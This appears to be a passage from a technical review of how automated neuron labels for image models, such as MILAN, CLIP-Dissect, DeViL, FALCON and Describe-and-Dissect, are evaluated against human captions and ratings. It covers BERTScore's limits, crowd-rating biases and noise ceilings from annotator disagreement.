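MILAN's labels are shorter and less varied than the human captions, a weakness suggested by the last column but not reflected in the scores. MILAN labelled 8,736 BigGAN neurons with only 202 different words, using about two words per label. The annotators had used 1,147 different words for a single layer of one of the two BigGAN networks. Over all 13 splits, MILAN's labels average 2.7 words and draw on 1,002 different words, while the human captions average 4.5 words and draw on 4,597. Yet 0.34 is one of the better scores among the strict splits. A label can apparently omit much of the detail in a human caption with little effect on its BERTScore.

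### Three failures and a sanity check

Hernandez and colleagues published three of MILAN's failures. One involves an AlexNet neuron that an annotator had described as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". MILAN labeled it "noodle dishes", apparently because it mistook brass instruments for noodles. The label is plainly wrong, but the reference caption isn't much use either, because it covers so many things that a reader could hardly predict which new images would activate the neuron.

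A BigGAN neuron responded to what an annotator called "sea life", but MILAN labelled it "similar color patterns". The researchers attribute the mismatch to a concept missing from the training captions. A lenient rater might approve MILAN's label, since sea creatures may well have similar colours, but comparing it with the reference caption at least shows that the sea life is missing.

For a neuron in the vision transformer, the annotator wrote "the crowd", but MILAN wrote "athletes", which describes the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. This may have happened because the captioner applies the mask to features that ResNet101 has already computed. The deeper features draw on a wide area of the picture, so information about the athletes can leak into the features for the crowd. The mistake would probably lower the BERTScore only slightly, because "crowd" and "athletes" are related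 words.

The researchers describe the experiments behind these scores as "a sanity check of the learned models underlying MILAN" and not as direct evidence that the labels are useful or reliable. They argue that the final test of a tool is whether it gives people insights they can act on, and they offer their applications as evidence that MILAN does.

The most convincing application of MILAN's labels was reducing errors caused by misleading text. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct category name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with a random name there. It got 58.8 percent right, compared with 69.9 percent on pictures without the misleading text. MILAN's labels for 300 of the 1,024 neurons they examined contained "text", "word" or "letter". They ranked these neurons by how little the classifier depended on them for ordinary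 pictures. Deleting the first 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, while applying the same procedure to all neurons, whatever their label, gained less than one point. The labels must therefore have separated text neurons from others fairly well. But the result depends only on that one coarse distinction, and the researchers used misleading pictures to decide how many neurons to delete. When they made that decision without misleading pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

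The researchers looked for face neurons by inspecting every neuron whose label mentioned a face or part of one. They counted 213 face neurons in ordinary models and 142 in models trained on blurred faces. Inspecting the neurons guards against counting ones that were wrongly labeled, but this method misses any face neuron whose label doesn't mention faces.

### DeViL and a margin of 0.001

Once the captions were public, other researchers could use them to compare methods. In *DeViL*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) ran two newer captioners on the same 13 splits. Their system, DeViL, trains a transformer to translate a vision model's features into a prompt for a ready-made language model, which writes the description. They had designed it to describe a single position in a single image, so for this test they trained it on MILANNOTATIONS and pooled the features of each neuron's 15 masked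 images. The other, ClipCap, is a general image captioner that links CLIP to a language model in a similar way.

The average BERTScores were 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for ClipCap and 0.382 for DeViL. A version of DeViL that processes images with ResNet101, as MILAN does, scored 0.384. Dani and colleagues acknowledge that the margins are small but argue that small differences in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking.

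Results from machine translation give that view some support. Zhang and colleagues compared the average BERTScore of competing translation systems with human ratings of the same systems. The correlation was 0.988 or higher for translation into English from six of seven languages, but 0.499 for Turkish, which had only five systems to compare. An average over many texts can thus rank systems very well, though a ranking of a few systems can also be wrong.

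DeViL beats MILAN on 11 of the 13 splits and loses on two, a consistent but narrow lead. The average difference of 0.02 would be about 0.003 on the raw scale. Against ClipCap, DeViL wins five splits, loses four and ties four. Its lead is 0.001, and ClipCap would be slightly ahead without one split, the 499 held-out neurons of BigGAN trained on Places365. DeViL leads ClipCap on five other measures of caption similarity, including CIDEr (33.7 to 25.1), which gives more weight to matches on rare phrases. DeViL's wording is probably a little closer to the annotators', but the BERTScore results are no reason to prefer it to an ordinary captioner trained on the same data.

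BERTScore is an even weaker guide for single labels. *From the Laboratory to Real-World Application* (2025) compared BERTScores with human judgements of whether computer-written scene descriptions were correct. The correlations ranged from 0.229 to 0.483 across three settings, so even at best, BERTScore accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. Scene descriptions are longer than neuron labels, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Still, using BERTScore to decide which of a network's labels to trust would often lead to bad choices.

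A label can also score lower because it is more accurate than the reference. Dani and colleagues show a neuron that DeViL labelled "hands and arms". The human captions and MILAN mentioned only hands, although arms are also visible in the masked images. The extra word has no exact counterpart in the reference, so it lowers precision much as a wrong word would.

### Newer methods work without the dataset

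Several recent methods do not learn from human captions of neurons. *LaVCa* (2025), which applies the same kind of labelling to small regions of the human visual cortex, notes that MILAN is difficult to scale because it needs annotated data, and instead uses large language models that need no additional training. *LINE* (2026) also labels neurons without training a model for the task. By then, general captioning models had improved so much that a specialised set of 60,000 captions offered less of an advantage than in 2022.

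MILANNOTATIONS has also become less useful as a benchmark. Each reference caption belongs to one neuron in one network, so it can't be used to score labels for any other network. *LINE* covers DINOv3, a much later relative of the DINO model in the dataset, but MILANNOTATIONS has no human captions for DINOv3's neurons. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels neurons in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, as well as features that a second network extracts from CLIP. Its data come from ImageNet, the photo collection COCO, and ISIC 2019, a set of skin lesion images. To score labels for a skin lesion model against human captions, as MILAN did, researchers would have to collect new captions, probably from dermatologists, at a cost well above $0.08 each.

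## 2022 to 2025: people rate the labels of competing methods

Approval ratings, in which people judge a finished label, require no reference captions, so researchers can use them for any network, even one that nobody has annotated. Bau and colleagues collected such ratings as yes-or-no votes in 2017. From 2022, researchers asked for graded answers, and some showed the same person labels from several methods.

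Asking raters whether a label fits, instead of asking them to write one, avoids penalizing labels for differences in wording. A rater could approve "brown snakes", "long, thin objects" and "chains, poles and animals" for the same ResNet152 neuron, while BERTScore would give each a lower score for not resembling the other two.

The drawback is that the label now influences the person who judges it. If a neuron responds to blue but most of its top images happen to be underwater photographs, a rater who reads "underwater" will look for water and find it. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron in the first layer of ResNet-152 that CLIP-Dissect labelled "underwater", although it probably detects blue. The human annotators had made the same mistake without seeing a label, so a rater who has just read the word is unlikely to catch it.

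### CLIP-Dissect's two studies

For their first study, Oikarinen and Weng drew 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two classifiers, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Two evaluators judged whether each neuron's label matched its ten top-activating images. "Yes" meant that the label described most of the ten well. "Maybe" meant that it fitted three to six images, or fitted most of them but was too generic or slightly off. With yes scored as 1, maybe as 0.5 and no as 0, the 1,000 answers averaged 0.655.

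Oikarinen and Weng summarise this as a good match for 65.5 percent of the neurons. The average alone can't support that reading because, as they note, a layer would score 0.5 if every label were a "maybe" or if half the labels were perfect and half were wrong.

The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4 percent of the neurons, and one said yes while the other said no for only 2.4 percent. Some agreement would occur by chance. As a rough estimate, if each evaluator said yes to 50 percent of the labels, maybe to 31 percent and no to 19 percent, the average would be 0.655, and two people giving those answers at random would agree on 38 percent of the neurons and give opposite answers on 19 percent. The real evaluators agreed far more often and contradicted each other far less, and in nearly all their disagreements one of them answered "maybe".

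Oikarinen and Weng also used the answers to test whether the similarity score that CLIP-Dissect computes for each label can identify poor labels. Evaluators gave labels with a similarity score above 0.16 an average rating of 0.75, and the others an average of 0.53. Oikarinen and Weng chose the cut-off to produce the 0.75, but the gap still suggests that a low similarity score is a useful warning. By this cut-off, 30 percent of the neurons in ResNet-18 and 22 percent of those in ResNet-50 had no simple label.

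Oikarinen and Weng added a second study after the conference version of their paper. It covered up to 200 neurons per layer. For each neuron, three raters on Mechanical Turk scored their agreement with the label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average score was 3.57.

| Network and raters | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, two evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 |
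| ResNet-50, two evaluators (0 to 1) | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-18, crowd (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| ResNet-50, crowd (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |

Both groups liked the labels best in the first layer, where many neurons detect colours, and least in the middle layers. But the evaluators' answers covered only ten images per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng also looked at a wider sample of images for the neurons with the best-matching labels. The labels still fit the top 0.1 percent of images quite well, but many images from the top 1 and 5 percent were only loosely related to the label.

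### Random words score 2.61

As a sanity check, Oikarinen and Weng labeled ten neurons per layer with words picked at random from the word list. Raters should have strongly disagreed with nearly all of these labels, giving an average rating close to 1, but the average was 2.61.

Since random words scored 2.61, the scale effectively starts at about 2.6. CLIP-Dissect's 3.57 is 40 percent of the way from 2.61 to a perfect 5, compared with 64 percent when measured from 1. This is the same kind of correction as rescaling BERTScore, and it is approximate because so few neurons received random words.

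Some workers presumably clicked without looking, but that can't fully explain the random words' average of 2.61 if those clicks were spread evenly over the scale. Such clicks would average 3. If everyone else gave the random words a 1, about 80 percent of the answers would have to be careless to produce 2.61. The attentive 20 percent would then have to rate CLIP-Dissect's real labels at 5.9 to bring their overall average up to 3.57, and the scale ends at 5. Mediocre labels therefore get respectable scores either because careless workers tend to click "agree" or because attentive ones are lenient and can find some connection between almost any word and ten photographs.

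### Class names as an answer key

Oikarinen and Weng needed no raters for the output neurons, those in a classifier's last layer, because the name of each neuron's category is the correct label. They compared each automated label with that name by converting both to vectors and computing the cosine between them. They did this once with CLIP's text encoder and once with mpnet, a language model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors.

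The table gives their results for ResNet-50, along with the scores that Bai and colleagues later reported for Describe-and-Dissect on the same neurons.

| Method | Word list | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden concepts | 0.693 | 0.295 |
| MILAN | none | 0.708 | 0.279 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | none | 0.760 | 0.459 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden concepts | 0.739 | 0.420 |
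| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.746 | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 10,000 common words | 0.766 | 0.470 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

The word list matters more than the choice of method. The five rows for CLIP-Dissect use the same algorithm, neurons and images with different word lists, and the mpnet score ranges from 0.42 to 0.97. With the class names as its list, CLIP-Dissect picked exactly the right one for 95 percent of the neurons, but researchers who label hidden neurons don't have a list that is certain to contain the answer.

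Oikarinen and Weng compared CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection more fairly by giving both the same words and images. For ResNet-18, they used the 267 Places365 categories whose names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect got 58 percent exactly right and Network Dissection 44 percent, even though only Network Dissection could use the human annotations of the images.

The two encoders also rank MILAN and Network Dissection differently, with MILAN ahead by the CLIP cosine and behind by the mpnet cosine. Bai and colleagues added BERTScore, on which Describe-and-Dissect got 0.829 and MILAN 0.821. These look like raw scores. Rescaling them with a baseline of 0.831, as in the software's example, would put both slightly below zero.

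Good scores on output neurons may not carry over to hidden ones. Training pushes each output neuron towards a single category that already has a short name, whereas a hidden neuron may respond to a texture, part of an object or several unrelated things. Bai and colleagues replaced the captioning model in Describe-and-Dissect with CLIP and a list of 20,000 words. The mpnet score against class names on output neurons barely changed, falling from 0.459 to 0.447. But when they inspected hidden neurons, they found that single words often failed to capture what the images had in common.

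Oikarinen and Weng tried to extend the test to the last hidden layer. For each image, they found the hidden neuron that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, then guessed the predicted category from that neuron's label alone. With CLIP-Dissect's labels, the guess was right for 10.3 percent of images, compared with 3.4 percent for Network Dissection's and 2.3 percent for MILAN's. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right for 0.1 percent. High scores aren't possible on this test because a neuron can help to identify a category without sharing its meaning, as a snow neuron does for "ski resort".

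A label can pass the class-name test even if raters would reject it. Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect on CIFAR-100, an image set that contains no birds, and the method still named the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. For two heron neurons, the top-activating images showed dolphins and dinosaurs. A rater who saw only those images would presumably reject "heron", although it is the correct label.

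### FALCON and the choice of neurons

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced FALCON, a CLIP-based method that describes a neuron with a handful of words. It takes the images that activate the neuron above a threshold and crops each one to the region responsible. CLIP then finds the five best-matching captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images from the web. Every word *w* in these captions gets a score:

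$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q\in T}\max_{p}\,C^{w}_{q,p}$$

Here *T* is the set of cropped images. *C* is the CLIP similarity between image *q* and its *p*-th caption if that caption contains the word, and 0 otherwise. A word scores highly only if it appears in well-matched captions for many of the images.

FALCON then removes words that are too broad. It searches for images that resemble the first set but barely activate the neuron, and discards any word that also describes them. One neuron fired on komondors, dogs with a corded white coat. The words "white" and "dog" also described the contrasting images, so FALCON dropped both and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". A similar step would rule out the label "animal" for a dog neuron, as long as the image set contained suitable pictures of other animals.

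In the first of two Mechanical Turk studies, workers saw both groups of images and FALCON's six highest-ranked words for each neuron. Kalibhat and colleagues report that three workers judged each of 600 words and that 84.23 percent were relevant. The published percentages fit a slightly smaller set of 558 words for 93 neurons, with 470 of the words relevant. The top-ranked word was relevant for 94.6 percent of the neurons, a higher rate than for the six words overall, so FALCON's ranking is informative.

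The other figures from this study are weaker evidence. Kalibhat and colleagues report a recall of about 84 percent for the first five words, which is the share of relevant words among FALCON's six that are also among its first five. Ranking the six at random would give 83 percent, and the measure ignores anything FALCON failed to find. The instructions are also unclear, since workers marked the related words according to the main text but the unrelated ones according to a table caption. The scoring rule fits the caption, because a word counted as unrelated if at least 65 percent of workers had marked it. A worker who marked nothing would therefore have approved every word.

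In the second study, which covered 115 neurons, workers chose which of three descriptions best fitted the first group of images and not the contrasting group. They picked FALCON's 86.40 percent of the time, MILAN's 13.47 percent and Network Dissection's 0.12 percent. For the komondor neuron, "dogs" would be a poor answer, even though most raters would accept it if they saw only the top-activating images. Testing whether labels are too broad is useful, but this test favored FALCON, because it had used the contrasting images to choose its words and the other two methods had never processed them.

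FALCON also had an easier set of neurons to label. Kalibhat and colleagues considered only those that activated strongly on more than ten images. In six models trained without category labels, 6 to 26 percent of the final-layer neurons qualified, but only 0.68 percent did in a standard ResNet-50 classifier. FALCON's approval rates therefore can't be compared with CLIP-Dissect's, which came from randomly chosen neurons. *CoSy* (2024), a later comparison of labelling methods, notes this restriction on neurons and tests FALCON both with and without it.

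Many of the remaining neurons seemed to have no describable theme, and Kalibhat and colleagues explained some of them in pairs. For example, one neuron responded to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another responded to rockets and morels. The images that strongly activated both neurons showed only morels.

### Describe-and-Dissect against three older methods

Bai and colleagues compared four methods in a paper published in a journal in 2025. Mechanical Turk workers saw a neuron's ten top-activating images and four labels, one from each method. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each label accurately described most of the images, then chose the best one. Three workers judged each of 800 neurons from ResNet-50 and 200 from ResNet-18, which gave 3,000 responses at $0.08 each.

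| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.71% | 3.33 | 12.62% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.29% | 3.14 | 13.32% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11% | 3.52 | 19.39% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.89% | 4.14 | 54.67% |

Describe-and-Dissect's lead is much too large to be due to chance. Crowd averages seem fairly reproducible, since CLIP-Dissect's ratings are similar to those in Oikarinen and Weng's crowd study, where the same four blocks averaged 3.44 for ResNet-50 and 3.55 for ResNet-18. If random words would score about 2.6 here too, the labels of MILAN and Network Dissection scored only 0.5 to 0.7 points higher.

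Bai and colleagues were testing their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, and several design choices favoured it. Most importantly, raters saw the images that Describe-and-Dissect had selected. Bai and colleagues argue that this was the best available choice because their image set includes the sets that the other methods used. But they ranked images by average activation over the whole picture, and they acknowledge that ranking by the highest activation at any point would probably suit MILAN better. MILAN also describes only the active region of each image, and the raters saw the images without any highlighting. Some of MILAN's labels probably described that region accurately, but the raters were not shown which region it was.

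CLIP-Dissect also ranks images by average activation, so it was at less of a disadvantage. But it bases its label on the top 100 images and gives the hundredth almost as much weight as the first, so a label that suits all 100 may not be the best one for the first ten. Describe-and-Dissect prompts a language model to summarise what most of the top images' captions have in common, which is very close to what the raters were judging. Bai and colleagues themselves advise taking such comparisons "with a grain of salt".

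Bai and colleagues discarded any response in which the worker's choice of best label was not among the labels they had rated highest. This left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18, or 73 percent overall. The rule doesn't depend on which method wrote a label, so it has no obvious bias towards Describe-and-Dissect. It probably widened the gaps between all the methods by removing noise.

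The check can't have removed all the noise. A worker who picks four ratings and a favourite at random passes 36 percent of the time. A worker who gives all four labels the same rating always passes, because the favourite only has to be among the highest rated. If careful workers always passed and all the discarded responses came from random clicking, about 42 percent of the original responses were random, as were about a fifth of those kept.

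Raters may also have favored broad labels. Bai and colleagues show that Describe-and-Dissect can give a label such as "patterned items" when a neuron is polysemantic or hard to interpret. Such a label may well describe most of the ten images, but it would poorly predict which other images activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* ranked CLIP-Dissect above Describe-and-Dissect in an automated comparison using ImageNet's full validation set.

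To help choose among its candidate labels, Describe-and-Dissect tests them on newly generated images. In a smaller study with 400 ratings, this step raised the average from 3.84 to 3.97, with no gain in the first block. The method's ratings therefore seem to depend mostly on the phrases it writes, and only a little on this check. However, a captioning model is not always better than a search through existing captions. When Kalibhat and colleagues replaced FALCON's search with captions from BLIP-2, a newer version of the model in Describe-and-Dissect, raters preferred the original 58 percent of the time.

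The evidence shows only that people find Describe-and-Dissect best describes the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which is a narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest. Bai and colleagues also scored the methods against MILANNOTATIONS, but decided that its captions were too noisy to show which method was best.

### Studies of 2025 and 2026

More recent studies often examine sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. Researchers hope each feature will have one meaning, unlike a polysemantic neuron.

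Human studies of these features have not always tested labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked Mechanical Turk workers 1,000 questions about how similar the top-activating images were, and compared the answers with an automatic score. A feature can do well on that test without having a label. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) asked people to rate text on a three-point scale from "does not describe the image" to "describes the image". But each text described a single image, so the ratings do not directly measure whether a label fits a feature.

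Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, give another reason to be wary of judging labels by the images that activate a feature most strongly. In microscope pictures of tissue, a feature for unusually pale staining may activate most strongly on empty slides, and a rater who saw those slides would reject the correct label. Software that writes labels from such images can also produce worse labels. Meissen and colleagues used a multimodal model instead of human raters to measure how well a label predicted which new images would activate a feature. On the tissue images, labels written from the most extreme examples scored 63.6 percent, and labels written from a broader range scored up to 69.9 percent. On synthetic faces, which have fewer such outliers, strongly activating images gave better labels than a broader range did.

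Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked people to make predictions instead of approving labels. Participants described what a feature's top images had in common, then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to other images. The study used only two features, and most participants correctly identified them as "branches" and "water".

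Predicting the activations was harder. The correlation between a person's predictions and the true activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, but varied widely between people (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31). Raters would probably have given the labels "branches" and "water" high marks, yet people who had found these concepts themselves made quite inaccurate predictions. Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature at all. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or almost all of these six, and those participants had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

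## 2024 to 2025: how far annotators disagree, and what that does to the scores

Three people captioned each neuron in MILANNOTATIONS, so the dataset also shows how closely people agree. In an appendix, Hernandez and colleagues give the average BERTScore between captions of the same neuron. The table compares those figures with MILAN's scores. For the two BigGAN networks, MILAN had trained on other neurons of the same network. For each of the other five, it had trained only on captions from the remaining six networks.

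| Network | Annotators with one another | MILAN with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.34 |

On every network, MILAN's labels are closer to the human captions than those captions are to one another. MILAN scores lowest on the Places365 version of ResNet152, where the annotators agree least. The captions there may be harder to match, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that MILAN's labels are worse. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that some networks have clearer top-activating images than others.

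### How software can match people better than they match each other

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared human judgements of the sentiment of tweets in 13 languages with a classifier's output. Its main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on the classifier's performance, which roughly means that software can't agree with people more than people agree with one another. For Albanian and Spanish, the classifier did barely better than chance, and the annotators agreed with one another about as poorly.

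The rule can fail because part of every caption is peculiar to the person who wrote it. When one person's caption is scored against another's, the peculiarities of both lower the score. A label with no peculiarities loses points only for those in the reference. Each caption is represented as a vector in an embedding space, and the similarity of two captions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Two captions at right angles have a similarity of 0, but a vector halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 with each.

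MILAN tends towards such middle positions because its captioner learns from thousands of captions what people are likely to write. Its labels are shorter and less varied than the annotators' captions, and adjectives make up 19.8 percent of its words, compared with 9.4 percent of theirs. Where one annotator wrote "fruit, insects, food", MILAN's label was "food", leaving out details that another annotator might also have left out.

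Software can also learn the habits of the particular people who labelled its data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classified brain recordings as normal or abnormal. On the TUAB dataset, they scored above the usual range of expert agreement, 82 to 88 percent. The paper's explanation is that a model can learn to replicate the judgement of the team that labelled the data, even where other experts would disagree. On the AutoTUAB dataset, the models only approached the top of that range. A similar effect could have raised MILAN's scores if a few workers wrote a large share of the captions.

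Part of MILAN's lead, and possibly nearly all of it, may come from the scoring rule. Hernandez and colleagues describe their scores only as "relative to human annotations". That could mean the average over a neuron's three captions, or the score for the closest one, which is the BERTScore software's rule according to PyUp. If a label were no closer to each caption than the captions are to one another, its average score for ResNet152 on ImageNet would be 0.21. If its three scores were also independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, the highest would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above that mean, or 0.34, compared with MILAN's 0.35.

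### The noise ceiling

For scores that are correlations, simple algebra gives the size of the advantage that an error-free label has over a person. Suppose that several people rate how strongly a concept is present in each of many images. Person *j*'s ratings are

$$X_j = T + E_j$$

where *T* is the right answer for each image and *E<sub>j</sub>* is that person's error. The right answers have variance σ<sub>T</sub>², and each person's errors have variance σ<sub>E</sub>². The errors are unrelated to *T* and to other people's errors, so *T* is all that two people's ratings have in common. Their correlation is

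$$r=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

A perfect label would reproduce *T* exactly. Its correlation with one person's ratings is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}}=\sqrt{r}$$

If two people correlate at 0.21, a perfect label correlates with either of them at 0.46, which is the noise ceiling for a comparison with one person. A label can fall well short of that ceiling and still match a person better than a second person does.

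Averaging the ratings of *k* people cancels some of their errors. The error variance falls to σ<sub>E</sub>²/*k*, and the ceiling rises to

$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

The fraction under the root is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions to it.

| Correlation between two people | Ceiling, one person | Ceiling, average of 3 | Ceiling, average of 10 |
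|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

A perfect label would score 0.46 in a study with one rater per image and 0.85 in a study with ten. Raw correlations from studies with different numbers of raters therefore aren't comparable, although dividing each by its ceiling removes much of the difference. The derivation suits studies in which raters mark images, and *Beyond Top Activations* includes an analysis of how consistently raters do this.

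The derivation assumes that all raters' errors are about equally large. If a few careless raters make much larger errors than the rest, the formula's ceiling is too low for the careful raters and too high for the careless ones.

It also assumes a single right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which sets out a statistical framework for human labelling, starts from the same assumption and then relaxes it to let each annotator have a different stable answer. Suppose one rater counts people as animals and another doesn't. The formula above counts their difference as error, though neither rater has made a mistake. No label could then match both raters perfectly, and the ceiling describes only how well a label can match what they agree on.

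The square root applies to BERTScore only by analogy. There is no simple way to average three captions, and BERTScore matches individual words instead of correlating two series of numbers. Its zero point also differs because it comes from the random sentence pairs in *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*.

Taking the square root anyway gives "ceilings" of 0.41 to 0.52 for the seven networks, and MILAN reaches 71 to 76 percent of them on the four classifiers. But on the Places365 version of BigGAN, it scores 0.52, above the ceiling of 0.49 (the square root of 0.24). Since a label can exceed a true ceiling only by chance, either the analogy fails for this network or the score counts only the closest of the three captions.

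### "Depiction" beats every method

Bai and colleagues tried to use MILANNOTATIONS to compare Describe-and-Dissect with two older methods. Because the captions were noisy, they used only neurons they considered reliable, where two of the three captions had a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.81. They drew 103 such neurons at random from the four intermediate layers of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The version of MILAN they tested was trained only on networks for Places365, so its training data did not include these captions.

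They also scored a trivial alternative, which gave every neuron the label "depiction".

| Compared with the captions | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine | BERTScore (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.7390 | 0.1970 | 0.8368 |
| MILAN | 0.7698 | 0.1391 | 0.8472 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7766 | 0.1089 | 0.8489 |
| "depiction" for every neuron | 0.7864 | 0.2496 | 0.8541 |
| Annotators with one another | 0.7884 | 0.1215 | 0.8482 |

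The ranking of the three methods depends on the measure. Describe-and-Dissect ranks first by CLIP cosine and BERTScore but last by mpnet cosine, which puts CLIP-Dissect first. Bai and colleagues elsewhere in the paper call CLIP cosine the better indicator for generated labels, but these results give no independent reason to prefer it.

"Depiction" has a higher average than every method on all three measures, though a word that carries no information about any neuron should not come close to winning. In the last layer, Describe-and-Dissect beats it, barely by CLIP cosine (0.7825 to 0.7820) and more clearly by BERTScore (0.8539 to 0.8475).

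The filter did little to prevent this. Even among the selected neurons, the average CLIP cosine between annotators was 0.7884, below the threshold that one pair of captions had to exceed for a neuron to be selected. The threshold was also lenient, since the word "depiction" has an average cosine of 0.7864 with unrelated captions. CLIP cosines between short texts evidently fall in a narrow range, as raw BERTScores do.

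Vague labels have an advantage when the captions for a neuron differ widely and the score is the average similarity to them. For the ResNet152 neuron that one annotator captioned "brown snakes", suppose the label "snakes" has a similarity of 0.6 with that caption and 0.1 with each of the other two, for an average of 0.27. The label "objects" might have a similarity of 0.3 with all three and so a higher average, although it would suit almost any neuron. If only the closest caption counted, "snakes" would score higher, at 0.6 to 0.3.

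"Depiction" also scores higher because of what all captions have in common, whichever neuron they describe. The mpnet scores allow a rough estimate of how much the captions share. Let *m* be the average of all the caption vectors, each scaled to length 1. A fixed word's average cosine with the captions can't exceed the length of *m*, so if "depiction" scores 0.25, *m* has a length of at least 0.25. The average cosine between two captions picked at random is the square of that length, so it must be at least 0.06. Two captions of the same neuron have an average cosine of 0.12. Assuming that Bai and colleagues averaged over all three captions, about half of the measured agreement would remain if each annotator had described a different neuron.

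With the usual baseline of 0.831, the BERTScores in the table rescale to about 0.10, both for MILAN and for the annotators compared with one another. Hernandez and colleagues reported 0.33 for a MILAN trained on Places365 networks and tested on ImageNet networks, and 0.21 for the annotators of this network. They also found that penalizing common captions raised MILAN's scores, which would be surprising if their scoring had rewarded vague labels. Both findings are easier to explain if their scores used the closest caption, though a different language model inside BERTScore could also account for some of the drop. In Bai and colleagues' figures, MILAN does not outscore the annotators on BERTScore.

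Bai and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too unreliable to serve as ground truth for comparing methods. They had some incentive to conclude the opposite, since their own method came first among the three on two measures. Their result is a strong reason to distrust any ranking based on average similarity to these captions, especially when the methods differ by a few thousandths. The captions may still be useful, because a different score might recover more of the information in them. For example, a score could subtract a label's similarity to other neurons' captions from its similarity to its own neuron's captions, so that using the same word for every neuron would score about zero.

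Another experiment in the same paper does penalise vagueness. Bai and colleagues labelled the neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, then found the neuron whose label was closest to the name of a category from another image set, such as CIFAR-100. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well that neuron's activation separated pictures of the category from other pictures. The AUC is the probability that a random picture of the category activates the neuron more strongly than a random picture of something else, so 0.5 is chance.

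| Image set | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| Places365 | 0.650 | 0.709 |

When several neurons tied for the closest label, the score was their average performance. If every neuron were labeled "depiction", all of them would tie, and the score would be that of an average neuron, presumably close to chance. Bai and colleagues suspect that MILAN did worse because its labels are generic, which may result from training on the noisy captions. If so, the vagueness that helps MILAN's labels agree with scattered captions also makes them less useful for finding a neuron.

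### Why annotators disagree

A single agreement figure for each network combines several causes of disagreement. One is careless work, which also affected the rating studies of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Writing a caption takes more effort than clicking on a scale, but a worker in a hurry can still describe the first two or three pictures and ignore the other twelve.

Asking annotators the same question twice is a good way to detect carelessness. In the Twitter study, annotators agreed with their own earlier answers more than with other people's in every dataset except one, which contained many low-quality Spanish annotations. If a worker's two captions for the same neuron differed as much as captions from two different workers, the cause would more likely be carelessness or difficult images than a real difference of opinion. MILANNOTATIONS doesn't allow this check because each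 neuron's three captions come from three different people.

Other disagreements are only about wording. For one BigGAN neuron, one annotator wrote "carriages and old cars" and another "antique cars". A rater would probably accept either caption, but comparing the two with BERTScore gives only partial credit.

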